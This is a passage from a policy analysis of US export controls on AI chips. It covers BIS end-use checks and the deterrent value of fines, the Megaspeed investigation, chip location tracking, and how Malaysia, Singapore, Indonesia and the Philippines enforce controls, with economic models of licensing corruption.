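The rule of November 2026 makes companies collect some of these records. According to National Law Review, BIS expects exporters to keep evidence of how a data centre checks its own customers. An exporter that ships without a licence must also warn the data centre to get BIS's permission before changing to a restricted use. These records will help investigators who already suspect something, but are less likely to expose a dishonest data centre, because the data centre supplies them.

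### What end-use checks cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. It carried out 1,786 of them after shipment and only 54 before deciding on a licence, when a bad result could still stop the sale. Officers stationed at US embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of the checks.

Dividing the 1,786 later checks by the 30,500 applications of 2025 gives about 6 per cent, which is not a reliable estimate of the share of licences that BIS verified. The checks are for the year to September, while the applications are for the calendar year. BIS refused or returned some of those applications, so no shipment followed. One licence can cover many shipments over several years, one visit can cover several shipments, and inspectors can also check goods that needed no licence. The total also includes everything BIS controls, so even a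 correct percentage would be weak evidence about AI chips.

BIS's annual report does not give the results of the checks. The State Department, which licenses arms exports, discloses more about the checks it runs under its Blue Lantern programme. According to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the department started more than 390 checks in 82 countries in fiscal 2025 and closed more than 350. It judged 27 per cent of the closed cases, or about 95, unfavourable.

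The most common reason, in 55 cases, was that someone refused to cooperate. In 29 cases officials had damaging information about the foreign party or thought it unreliable, and in 20 they could not confirm that the party had ordered or received the goods. In nine they could not confirm that the foreign party existed. The published reasons add up to more than 95, so some cases must have had more than one.

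State uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to decide which applications might need a check, so it mostly visits buyers it already doubts, and a buyer who turns inspectors away may only be hiding poor records. The 27 per cent therefore cannot be read as a rate of diversion. Congress can still see from these figures that non-cooperation is the main obstacle and that it is growing, up from 32 cases the year before. BIS did nearly five times as many checks, but nobody outside the government can tell how many of them went badly.

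BIS can punish non-cooperation. In October 2022 it announced that if a foreign government blocked a check for 60 days, BIS would put the company on its Unverified List, which makes it harder to export to that company. After another 60 days, BIS could add the company to the Entity List.

Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS received an extra $44 million for enforcement in fiscal 2026 and began hiring agents and overseas officers. BIS has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double the enforcement team.

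### How likely a fine has to be

The Export Control Reform Act limits a civil fine to twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of a few hundred thousand dollars, whichever is higher. For a large chip sale, the limit is therefore twice the value of the sale.

Suppose a dealer sells $10 million of chips to a forbidden buyer and makes a profit of 30 per cent, or $3 million. The maximum fine is $20 million. If the dealer expects to pay it with probability *p*, the expected fine is *p* × $20 million, which exceeds the profit only if *p* is more than 3 ÷ 20, or 15 per cent. More generally, the chance has to exceed the profit margin divided by the fine as a multiple of the sale:

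| Profit as a share of the sale | Chance needed if the fine is twice the sale | Chance needed if the fine equals the sale |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 30% | 15% | 30% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 75% |

A margin of 30 per cent is realistic for a smuggler. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that servers with Nvidia's B200 chips were selling in China for about 50 per cent more than in the United States. A dealer who buys a server for $300,000 and sells it for $450,000 makes $150,000, a third of the sale price, before paying for transport and middlemen.

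The 15 per cent is the chance of paying the maximum fine, so it is also harder to reach than it sounds. If officials notice 40 per cent of illegal sales, prove half of those and settle for half the maximum fine, the expected penalty is the same as a 10 per cent chance of the full fine, and the dealer in the example would still expect to profit.

An individual can get up to 20 years in prison. That may deter a manager whom the United States can arrest, even one who would risk the company's money. It matters much less to a dealer who never travels and lives in a country that won't extradite him.

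BIS can also take away a company's right to export or to receive US goods. It issued 29 such denial orders after criminal convictions in fiscal 2025. If the dealer in the example would also lose $50 million in earnings from lawful exports, the total penalty would be $70 million, and about a 4 per cent chance of being penalised would deter the sale. But a company formed for a single deal has no lawful business to lose, and it may have no money left by the time it is fined. The penalties therefore deter established companies more than the shell companies that smugglers use.

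A denial order can also be too severe for the government to keep in place. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from buying US goods for seven years, and ZTE soon announced that it had stopped its main operations. President Trump intervened, and Commerce lifted the ban in July after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and accept outside monitors. A similar order against Nvidia would hurt nearly every American AI developer, so Nvidia has little reason to expect one.

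### Cadence, Applied Materials and Super Micro

BIS presents 2025 as a turning point in enforcement. Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in calendar 2024 to about $324 million. But Cadence Design Systems alone accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties that BIS imposed in fiscal 2025. If Cadence counts as one of that year's 53 civil cases, the other 52 averaged about $250,000.

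Cadence makes software and hardware for designing chips. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS alleged that Cadence had reason to know that one Chinese customer was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. The company's lawyers spotted the warning signs and worked to drop the customer, but exports continued to an associated organisation. Cadence admitted 61 violations, pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and paid about $140 million in all.

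Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay a fine of about $252 million. After the US government put one of its customers on the Entity List, the company moved assembly and testing to South Korea to keep the business. BIS said the company's compliance staff had treated the equipment as Korean by using a test from import law that does not apply to export controls. The fine was the legal maximum of twice the value of the transactions, which puts the sales at about $126 million. At a 30 per cent margin, the profit would have been about $38 million, far less than the fine. Whether a fine of this size deters other companies depends on how likely they think they are to be caught.

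A company that breaks the rules by misreading them isn't weighing profit against risk, so fining it mainly gives other companies a reason to hire better compliance staff. The German manufacturer Bosch paid about $36 million in June 2026 after two subsidiaries supplied sensors and software to Huawei. BIS said that Bosch's small export-control team lacked the expertise to deal with a new rule.

None of these cases involved the sale of AI chips. In the case that most directly concerns them, prosecutors in New York charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to illegally export $2.5 billion of Super Micro's servers to China through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. One of the three is a co-founder of the server maker who was also an executive and board member. BIS calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. No court has found the defendants guilty.

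The Commerce and Justice departments count 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. That count is a better measure of chip enforcement than BIS's total of 65 convictions in fiscal 2025, because BIS's list of convictions includes people who sent guns to Mexico and a jig grinder to Russia. One of the longest sentences on the list, 16 years, went to a defendant in a case about aircraft and cocaine.

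### How many chips reach forbidden buyers

The best-known public estimate, published by CNAS in 2025, is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because CNAS had to work from scattered evidence, such as press reports and sellers' offers, and judge how much smuggling those sources missed.

The Financial Times tried to add up actual transactions, using sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved. It concluded in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months, a rate of at least $4 billion a year. CNAS's central estimate comes to $4.2 billion if each chip cost $30,000. The similarity is encouraging, though the two figures cover different years and the newspaper's is a minimum.

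Nvidia takes a very different view. It told MIT Technology Review in October that the diversion authorities and journalists had found was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the Super Micro charges, if prosecutors can prove them. If an eight-chip server costs $300,000 to $500,000, $2.5 billion would buy 40,000 to 67,000 chips.

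Nvidia's chief executive has since been less dismissive. He told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He said the chips leaked somewhere down a long supply chain, among the customers of Nvidia's customers (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

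These estimates give a rough test of whether fines are high enough overall. For fines alone to remove a 30 per cent profit, the total collected each year has to reach 30 per cent of illegal sales. On CNAS's central estimate, that means about $1.26 billion a year for AI chips. BIS's fines for all goods in 2025 totalled about a quarter of that. If only 10,000 chips got through, illegal sales were about $300 million and fines of $90 million would have been enough. Penalties come years after the sale, so one year's fines don't correspond exactly to that year's illegal sales. But unless diversion is near the bottom of the range, smugglers of AI chips probably have more to fear from prison than from fines.

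Random end-use checks would narrow the range. If BIS checked 300 past shipments of chips and could not account for 6, the true share of missing shipments would probably lie between about 0.7 and 4.3 per cent.

### The Entity List and the affiliates rule

A blacklisted company can trade under a new name, so the Entity List is useful only if officials keep adding to it.

BIS added 465 organisations to its Entity List in 2023. It added 82 in March 2025, 32 in September and 29 in October, and then stopped. Senator Elizabeth Warren, an opponent of the administration, complained in a letter of 29 July 2026, published by the Senate Banking Committee, that there had been no additions since 9 October 2025. The law firm Miller & Chevalier also found none in the first half of 2026. Warren cited a Reuters report that the government had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered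 security risks, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek.

BIS had meanwhile written a rule that would have reduced the need to add companies to the list. Under the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, restrictions on a listed company would automatically apply to any foreign company in which it owned at least 50%. Previously, they did not apply to a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS listed it too.

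The National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) explains how to measure ownership:

- Officials add together the stakes of different listed companies, so 30 per cent held by one and 20 per cent held by another is enough.
- The restrictions pass down a chain. If a listed company owns 60 per cent of a second company, which owns 60 per cent of a third, the third is covered even though the listed company's share of it works out at only 36 per cent.
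- Control without ownership does not count. A listed company that owns 49 per cent of a business and appoints its whole board falls outside the rule.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 without changing the rule's text. The rule will take effect again after that date unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the suspension as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its own restrictions on rare earth mineral exports.

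The truce may have been good for the United States, but exporters must now prepare for a rule that depends on the next round of trade talks. The resulting gap in controls matters less for AI chips, because BIS already requires a licence for chips going to companies whose ultimate parent is in China, whether or not the parent is on a list. It matters more for goods without such a rule, and for listed companies based outside the arms-embargoed countries.

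### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, shows how long it can take to settle whether a single customer diverted them. The Commerce and Justice departments gave their account in a joint statement of 17 November 2026, which MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarises:

- 2024: Commerce opens an investigation.
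- May 2025: Commerce asks Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspect the company's site and interview an executive. Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its list of companies it will not sell to.
- Afterwards: Justice takes the lead in a criminal investigation.

The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed, which says it complies with US export law and will cooperate. Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Korea Times reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments were blocked.

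A New York Times report gives a more complicated account of how the case reached Justice. Stanciuc (2026) relays the report in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* but has not verified it. In August 2025 Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, emailed the BIS agents to say that Kessler had given him permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to follow the rules strictly, according to a Commerce official. Some officials thought the contact could taint the investigation, and Justice then asked Commerce to pause its work.

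Teter's testimony to Congress confirms the contact, but it is much less clear whether it helped Megaspeed or Nvidia. There is no public evidence that he asked anyone to drop the case, and Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed two months earlier. A criminal investigation is also a greater threat to the company than Commerce's. But Nvidia had its own interest in the outcome, because investigators were examining its sales records. Although the agents refused the meeting, the contact delayed them if they had to stop work while lawyers considered whether it had damaged the case. The joint statement does not mention the emails or the pause.

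Nvidia's account of Megaspeed has become more cautious. *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) compares two statements that the chief executive prepared for hearings. On 1 December he wrote that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. By 3 December he wrote only that he had not believed it was diverting chips, which would remain true even if investigators proved that it had.

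Mast, the House committee chairman who released the licensing records, compared Nvidia's controls to those of a company that makes video game chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Huang told the Senate in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and a board committee on export controls. The Senate committee also wants to question the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and authorised a subpoena in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

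### Chips that report their location

If officials could verify each chip's location remotely, they would not have to wait for a tip or a site visit to learn that it had moved. The usual proposal is to estimate the chip's distance from the time a signal takes to travel. A computer at a known address in Singapore sends the chip a request, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key in its hardware so that another device cannot reply for it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 400 kilometres of the computer.

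Beijing is roughly 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a server in Singapore would wait at least 45 milliseconds for an answer from a chip in Beijing. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make it arrive any sooner than that. The method can easily distinguish Singapore from Beijing, but it would struggle to distinguish Hong Kong from Shenzhen, just across the border. A slow network may also make a chip that is where its licence allows look further away than it is.

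The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to track the location of advanced chips. It would accept inspections, signed statements from companies or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill's effect would depend largely on which of these the Commerce Department chooses, because company statements would add little to what exporters already collect. Infobae reports that location signals are the hardest option to evade, and that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found them to be the cheapest.

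The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two related bills on chip sales and chip-making equipment. Congress still had to pass the package.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course track the chips, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

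Nvidia's later actions weaken the claim that tracking is infeasible. Its Fleet Intelligence software, which helps customers monitor their chips, can detect which country the chips are in. According to Eastland, Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require the software for customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, and that it could support US government audits. This is progress, but Nvidia, which sells the chips, would run the checks, and the requirement covers only some of its customers. A smuggler who controls the machine would also probably find software easier to tamper with than a key in the hardware.

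Security is a more serious objection. Nvidia has argued against building hidden controls into chips because hackers could exploit them. Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 over suspected tracking features in the H20, and foreign buyers who distrust an American tracking device might choose Huawei. The security risk is smaller if the chip only responds to timing checks than if the same channel can also change how the chip works.

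Location signals could replace much of the routine work of counting chips, and would do it daily instead of once every several years. Inspectors would still have to find out why a chip had stopped responding. If 1 per cent of 500,000 tracked chips abroad failed or were unplugged each month, there would be 5,000 alerts a month, compared with 1,840 checks a year for all goods. Inspectors could manage this only by ignoring scattered failures and visiting sites where hundreds of chips stopped responding together.

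Even a perfect location signal would not show who owned a chip or who was renting it. Senator Maria Cantwell has cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, according to MeriTalk. Those chips could all have reported their locations accurately. To find out who was using chips remotely, officials would still depend on the data centre's customer records and on their own power to inspect them.

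The bill also would not let anyone disable a chip found in an unauthorised location. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. Smuggled chips would then be worth much less, because their licences could expire. But anyone who stole the keys for issuing licences could keep smuggled chips running, and an attacker who disrupted the licensing system might also shut down lawful data centres.

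## Whether weak administrations can run such a regime

US officials can't inspect most foreign data centres themselves, so they rely on the governments of the countries where the chips are located to do much of the checking. Some of those governments have well-trained customs officers and reliable courts, but others struggle to collect ordinary import duties.

For this purpose, an administration is weak if it can't identify who owns a company, inspect sites, keep records, resist pressure or prosecute offenders. A country may do some of these tasks well and others badly. How well it needs to do them depends on whether it merely hosts chips under another state's licence or issues licences of its own:

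| Task | Hosting chips under a US licence | Issuing its own licences |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying owners | Answering US questions about local companies | Deciding whether applicants are who they claim to be |
| Inspecting sites | Letting US inspectors in | Sending its own trained inspectors |
| Keeping records | Company registers and customs data | Also applications, conditions and totals |
| Resisting pressure | Not warning a favoured company of a visit | Refusing a favoured company |
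| Prosecuting | Punishing false declarations | Also punishing breaches of its own conditions |

US concern about diversion is a poor indicator of weak administration. Singapore is one of the five countries for which BIS now requires licences because of that concern, yet its administration is among the most capable in the world. Busy airports and dependable banks are as useful to smugglers as they are to honest traders. According to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1 per cent of the chips, because most go straight to other countries.

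### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia's trade ministry announced on 14 July 2025 that anyone exporting advanced US AI chips, or moving them through the country, would need a permit, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). Malaysia introduced the rule under American pressure to stop chips reaching China.

The legal directive behind the announcement seems to cover much less. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) explains that an exporter must give 30 days' notice if it knows or has reason to suspect that the chips may be used for a "restricted activity". The law defines this as work on weapons of mass destruction, or dealings with people who do such work. Officials then decide whether the exporter needs a permit. On a plain reading, a dealer who sends a thousand chips to a Chinese company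 to train a shopping assistant doesn't have to give notice.

The ministry has kept to the broader version of the rule, repeating in November 2026 that exporting such chips requires a permit, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. A smuggler's lawyer would raise the difference between the two versions in court. Prosecutors could avoid that argument by charging the smuggler with lying to customs, which is a serious offence whatever the chips are for.

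In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 72 AI servers worth RM52.9 million in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport, where the paperwork described them as "computer components", according to Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026). In October they seized another 30 servers worth RM49.5 million and linked them to the same network. The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport* reports at least five linked cases, worth more than RM100 million in total. No arrests had been reported by 28 October, according to AviationPros' *Malaysian Airport Customs Seize $12.1 Million in Suspected Smuggled AI Chips*.

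The seizures probably deter smugglers more than the fines do. A company that knowingly breaks the permit rule faces a fine of up to RM20 million. If the June shipment would have earned a profit of 30 per cent, or RM15.9 million, the fine would outweigh the profit only if the seller expected at least a 79 per cent chance of paying it in full. A smuggler whose servers are seized loses the profit and also what the servers cost. At the same margin, seizing 30 per cent of shipments would wipe out the profit even if nobody paid a fine.

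Inspections at the airport work only if the inspectors are honest. In January 2025 Malaysia's anti-corruption agency arrested 14 people, including six customs officers, over the smuggling of vapes through the airport's cargo centre. Malay Mail's *MACC nabs 14, including customs officers, in RM8m vape smuggling bust* (2025) reports that officers allegedly took thousands of ringgit per container to let it skip the scanners. If the allegations are true, a chip smuggler might have been able to bribe officers there too. But Malaysia also had an agency willing to watch the officers for three months and then arrest them.

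### What Malaysian officials can see

Records are the weakest point. Malaysia doesn't require a licence to import AI chips or make data centres name their users. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and said he had asked the United States for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

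BIS will soon be able to compile much of that list from licence applications under its November rule and from suppliers' monthly reports on sales to American-owned buyers. BIS could share the names with very little effort, though it might withhold those of companies under investigation.

Malaysia also plans to collect information itself, by requiring data centres to disclose their operators, locations, electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the duty would cover only chips under US export controls, and that the government expects to put a data centre bill to Parliament in 2027.

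Electricity use is a crude check on the number of chips. Suppose a data centre declares 5,000 H100s, which use up to 700 watts each, or 3.5 megawatts in total. The meter would show if the operator had installed none of them. But if the operator secretly sold 500, maximum use would fall by only 0.35 megawatts, which is probably less than the difference between a busy week and a quiet one. Critics cited in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) note that the minister did not say whether operators would also have to report serial numbers or whether officials would inspect sites. Without serial numbers, an operator could hide missing chips by installing cheaper ones in their place.

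A data centre's owner may not know much about the chips either. Many owners rent out space and power to tenants who bring their own servers and have their own customers. Speedmatrix, the tenant at the centre of the recent scandal, is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed. A rule that required disclosure only from owners would miss the tenants, who know who uses the chips.

On 12 November Johari said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. He couldn't see which law would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centres, according to bdnews24's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The next day his ministry said it was checking with customs whether chips had left the country and had never cleared the company. Johari was probably right about the law, since renting chips to Chinese customers does not seem to break any Malaysian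 rule. More inspectors would not change this difference in policy between Malaysia and the United States.

But his ministry also has a reason not to investigate too closely. It oversees the agency that attracts foreign investment, and data centres made up 35 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. An office that reported to a different minister might find it easier to investigate a large investor.

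Malaysia seems better at identifying owners. When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, it listed three of them as Malaysian. Malaysian officials pointed out that one of the three was Indonesian, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. Local filings also showed that the sole shareholder of another, MSFusion, was now a company in the Cayman Islands. Finding out who owns that company would require help from the Cayman authorities.

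### Singapore's prosecutions

Singapore has gone further with prosecutions. After an anonymous tip-off, police raided 22 locations on 26 February 2025 and charged three men the next day, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. By November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies. The latest charges concern 917 servers worth more than US$100 million, according to Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. Police have also blocked the sale of a S$55 million house, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports. The charges are still allegations.

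Singapore doesn't enforce US export controls, so prosecutors needed a crime under Singapore's own law. They charged the defendants with fraud, alleging that they lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus about who would use the servers. Other countries could copy this approach without passing a chip law, because nearly all punish fraud. The approach depends on sellers asking buyers about the end user and then giving the answers to the police.

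The Megaspeed case shows that even a capable administration can struggle to get evidence from abroad. Megaspeed and other companies had sent servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and police needed foreign records to find out whether the servers had gone anywhere else. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that the home affairs ministry complained of only "limited cooperation" from Super Micro, and that repeated requests to the US government since September 2025 had produced little. Police concluded that they had too little evidence to act against a former director for false declarations. None of the six other people under investigation had been in Singapore since the case began.

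Singapore and the United States investigated Megaspeed without coordinating. Singapore opened its case in February 2025 but says it learned of the American interest only when BIS inspected the company that June. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong now wants "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

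### Indonesia and the Philippines

Indonesia is a much poorer host country than Singapore. Early in 2026 its police searched Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary at the FBI's request and found unused server racks but no AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). The account comes from one unnamed official, who alleged that much of the hardware had gone to China. Shipping records cited in NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026) show that the subsidiary imported H100s and related parts between 2024 and 2026. The empty racks and the imports don't prove diversion, because the chips could have been at another site. But Indonesia allowed an inspection and passed on the result, which is what a host most needs to do.

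The Philippines shows how long a poorer state can take to set up export licensing. In 2004, United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 required every country to control exports that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The Philippines passed a law to do this in 2015. By 2020 its licensing office, the STMO, had registered 25 companies and issued two export authorisations, according to the country's trade department, DTI. PortCalls' *DTI-STMO authorizes 56 companies, registers 67 others to trade in strategic goods* reports that the office did not ban unauthorised exports until January 2023, almost 19 years after the resolution.

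The office has since grown busier. Its director, Sacedon-Dimayacyac (2024), reported 83 authorisations in an October 2024 presentation. That is tiny by BIS's standards, but enough for a small office to learn from. About forty agencies helped draft the rules. If each also had to approve every export, companies might stop applying.

### When several offices must approve

The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explain why in *Corruption* (1993). Suppose companies want 100 − *P* permits, where *P* is the total they must pay in bribes for each one. A single corrupt office maximises its income, *P*(100 − *P*), by charging 50. It issues 50 permits and collects 2,500.

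Now suppose each company needs a permit from two offices that set their bribes separately. The first office chooses *p*₁ to maximise *p*₁(100 − *p*₁ − *p*₂), so it charges (100 − *p*₂)/2. The second does the same, and both end up charging 33.3. Companies pay 66.7 in total and get only 33.3 permits, and the offices collect 2,222 between them. Each office ignores the fact that its own bribe drives away some of the other's customers. The problem gets worse as the number of offices rises:

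| Separate offices | Bribe to each | Total paid per company | Permits issued | Total bribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 9 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 900 |

Benjamin Olken and Patrick Barron tested the idea on Indonesian roads. Their surveyors accompanied truck drivers on 304 trips and saw them make more than 6,000 illegal payments, many of them at police and army checkpoints. When troops and police withdrew from Aceh province and the number of checkpoints fell, drivers paid more at each remaining checkpoint on the route, as the model predicts.

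Bribes exclude the applicants least willing to pay, and a smuggler with a rich customer may be willing to pay more than a university. Honest offices can have a similar effect if each adds its own delay without considering the others. So even someone who wants fewer chips exported may have reason to object to a system that issues fewer permits in these ways.

Shleifer and Vishny suggest letting several offices issue the same permit, so that an applicant who is asked for a bribe can go elsewhere. That works well for passports but would be dangerous for chip licences, because smugglers would go to whichever office checked applications least carefully. A single office with an outside auditor is safer.

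Their paper also distinguishes bribes paid on top of the official fee from bribes paid instead of it. A company that pays extra for a permit it deserves has a reason to complain, but when a smuggler pays an officer to let a shipment skip the scanner, both benefit and neither will report it. Complaint hotlines therefore help honest applicants but do little to expose smuggling.

Abhijit Banerjee's *A Theory of Misgovernance* (1997) explains why officials might create red tape even when a single office is in charge. Suppose two companies each value a licence at 100, but the larger can pay 90 and the smaller only 40. If a corrupt official charges 40, both will pay it, and he collects 80. He would like to charge the larger company 90, but it would pretend it could pay only 40. So he requires anyone paying 40 to also do months of otherwise useless paperwork, which is as bad for either company as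 losing 50. The larger company will now pay up to 90 to avoid the paperwork, and the smaller will still pay 40, so the official can collect 130.

Banerjee expects needless paperwork to be a worse problem in poor countries, where more applicants can't afford to pay what a licence is worth to them. An auditor could look for it by checking whether each form has ever led to a refusal or a new condition. If a form hasn't, the office should probably stop asking for it.

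### Copied institutions and wildlife permits

A government can also adopt the right laws and set up the right offices without being able to enforce the laws or run the offices. The development researchers Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock call this "isomorphic mimicry", after harmless snakes that look like venomous ones. Foreign donors can see a new law more easily than its enforcement, so they tend to reward governments for passing the law. Andrews and his colleagues also warn that giving a new office too much work too early can make it fail. They recommend starting with a specific local problem, trying solutions and keeping the ones that work.

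The Philippine record fits both the warning and the advice. In 2022 the STMO celebrated a rise from 86th to 49th place in an international ranking of export controls, when companies could still export without its permission. PortCalls' *DTI advises product verification even while STMA penalties remain suspended* describes an earlier stage, when breaking the law carried no penalty. A sceptic could call that mimicry, but introducing the law in phases, starting with exports, also gave the office time to learn before it had to punish anyone.

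The wildlife treaty CITES is a longer test, because rich and poor countries have run the same permit system since 1975. Each of its more than 180 members has an office that issues permits and a scientific body that judges whether an export would harm the species. For the most endangered species, the importing country must also issue a permit, so it can stop a shipment that the exporting country approved carelessly.

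Both checks failed in Guinea. Around 2010 its permit office approved the export of more than a hundred chimpanzees to China as captive-bred, although Guinea had no facility that bred them. China let them in. In 2013 the treaty's standing committee recommended that members stop commercial trade with Guinea in protected species. Guinean police arrested the former head of the permit office in 2015, and a court sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The false permits did more harm than having no permits, because they made smuggled animals look legal.

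The threat of a trade suspension, which is the easiest part of the system to copy, has pushed many members to pass laws they lacked. It is harder to establish how many species the treaty has saved, because members tend to protect a species only after it is in decline. Guinea's case suggests that BIS should not treat a host country's permit as proof that a chip shipment is safe unless someone else can check the facts behind it.

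### Designs for low capacity

A host country with few skilled officials should avoid asking them to judge whether a use is acceptable. They could instead check whether an importer has a valid US licence, a street address for the chips and a list of serial numbers. It is also harder for officials to take bribes for passing a check that a supervisor can repeat later, as with driving licences in Delhi.

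Licensing companies instead of shipments would also save work. Malaysia had 55 data centres in operation in November 2026 and had approved 117 projects. Six pairs of inspectors, with each pair visiting one site a week for 48 weeks, could make 288 visits a year, or about five per operating site. The licence would have to cover tenants that own servers, such as Speedmatrix, as well as their landlords. The Philippines already offers a global licence that covers several buyers or countries, according to STMO's *Citizen's Charter*.

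This design makes each licence very valuable, and a government may not dare to revoke one from a large employer. Smaller penalties, such as a temporary ban on buying more chips, would be easier to impose.

Countries in a region could share inspectors. Brazil and Argentina have done this for nuclear material since 1991, through a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's sites. Each country has a strong reason to check the other carefully. In South-East Asia, a shared register of serial numbers might have shown Singapore's police where the servers went after Malaysia. But these countries compete for data centres, and each might worry that its neighbours would use the register to find customers.

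A government can also hire private inspectors. In the 1980s and 1990s, many poorer countries paid firms to inspect imports in the exporting country before shipment. The economist Dean Yang found that customs revenue generally rose in countries that did this. But when the Philippines extended such inspections to smaller shipments, importers moved much of their trade to duty-free zones that the inspections did not cover, and Yang could not rule out that total evasion stayed the same. Malaysia's two large chip seizures also took place in a free trade zone, so inspectors hired to check chips would need access to those zones from the start.

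Outside inspectors can count servers and report what is missing, but they can't prosecute. A host country with weak courts could partly make up for this by requiring a deposit that the operator loses if chips disappear.

### Sovereignty, cost and access to compute

Malaysia and Singapore both say they don't enforce other countries' unilateral controls. The opposition MP Wan Ahmad Fayhsal asked in Malaysia's Parliament whether a trade agreement with Washington would oblige the country to join American sanctions on China, its largest trading partner, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports*. The ministry had previously said Malaysia would need to act only on shared concerns. The MP's question is reasonable, because the United States chose the rules and can change them without asking Malaysia.

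The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that "tolerate evasion" of its November rule. A country that ignores smuggling and one that can't detect it may have equally poor enforcement records. BIS could try to tell them apart by checking whether each country lets inspectors in, answers requests and prosecutes when it receives evidence. That standard would also require the United States to answer Singapore's requests.

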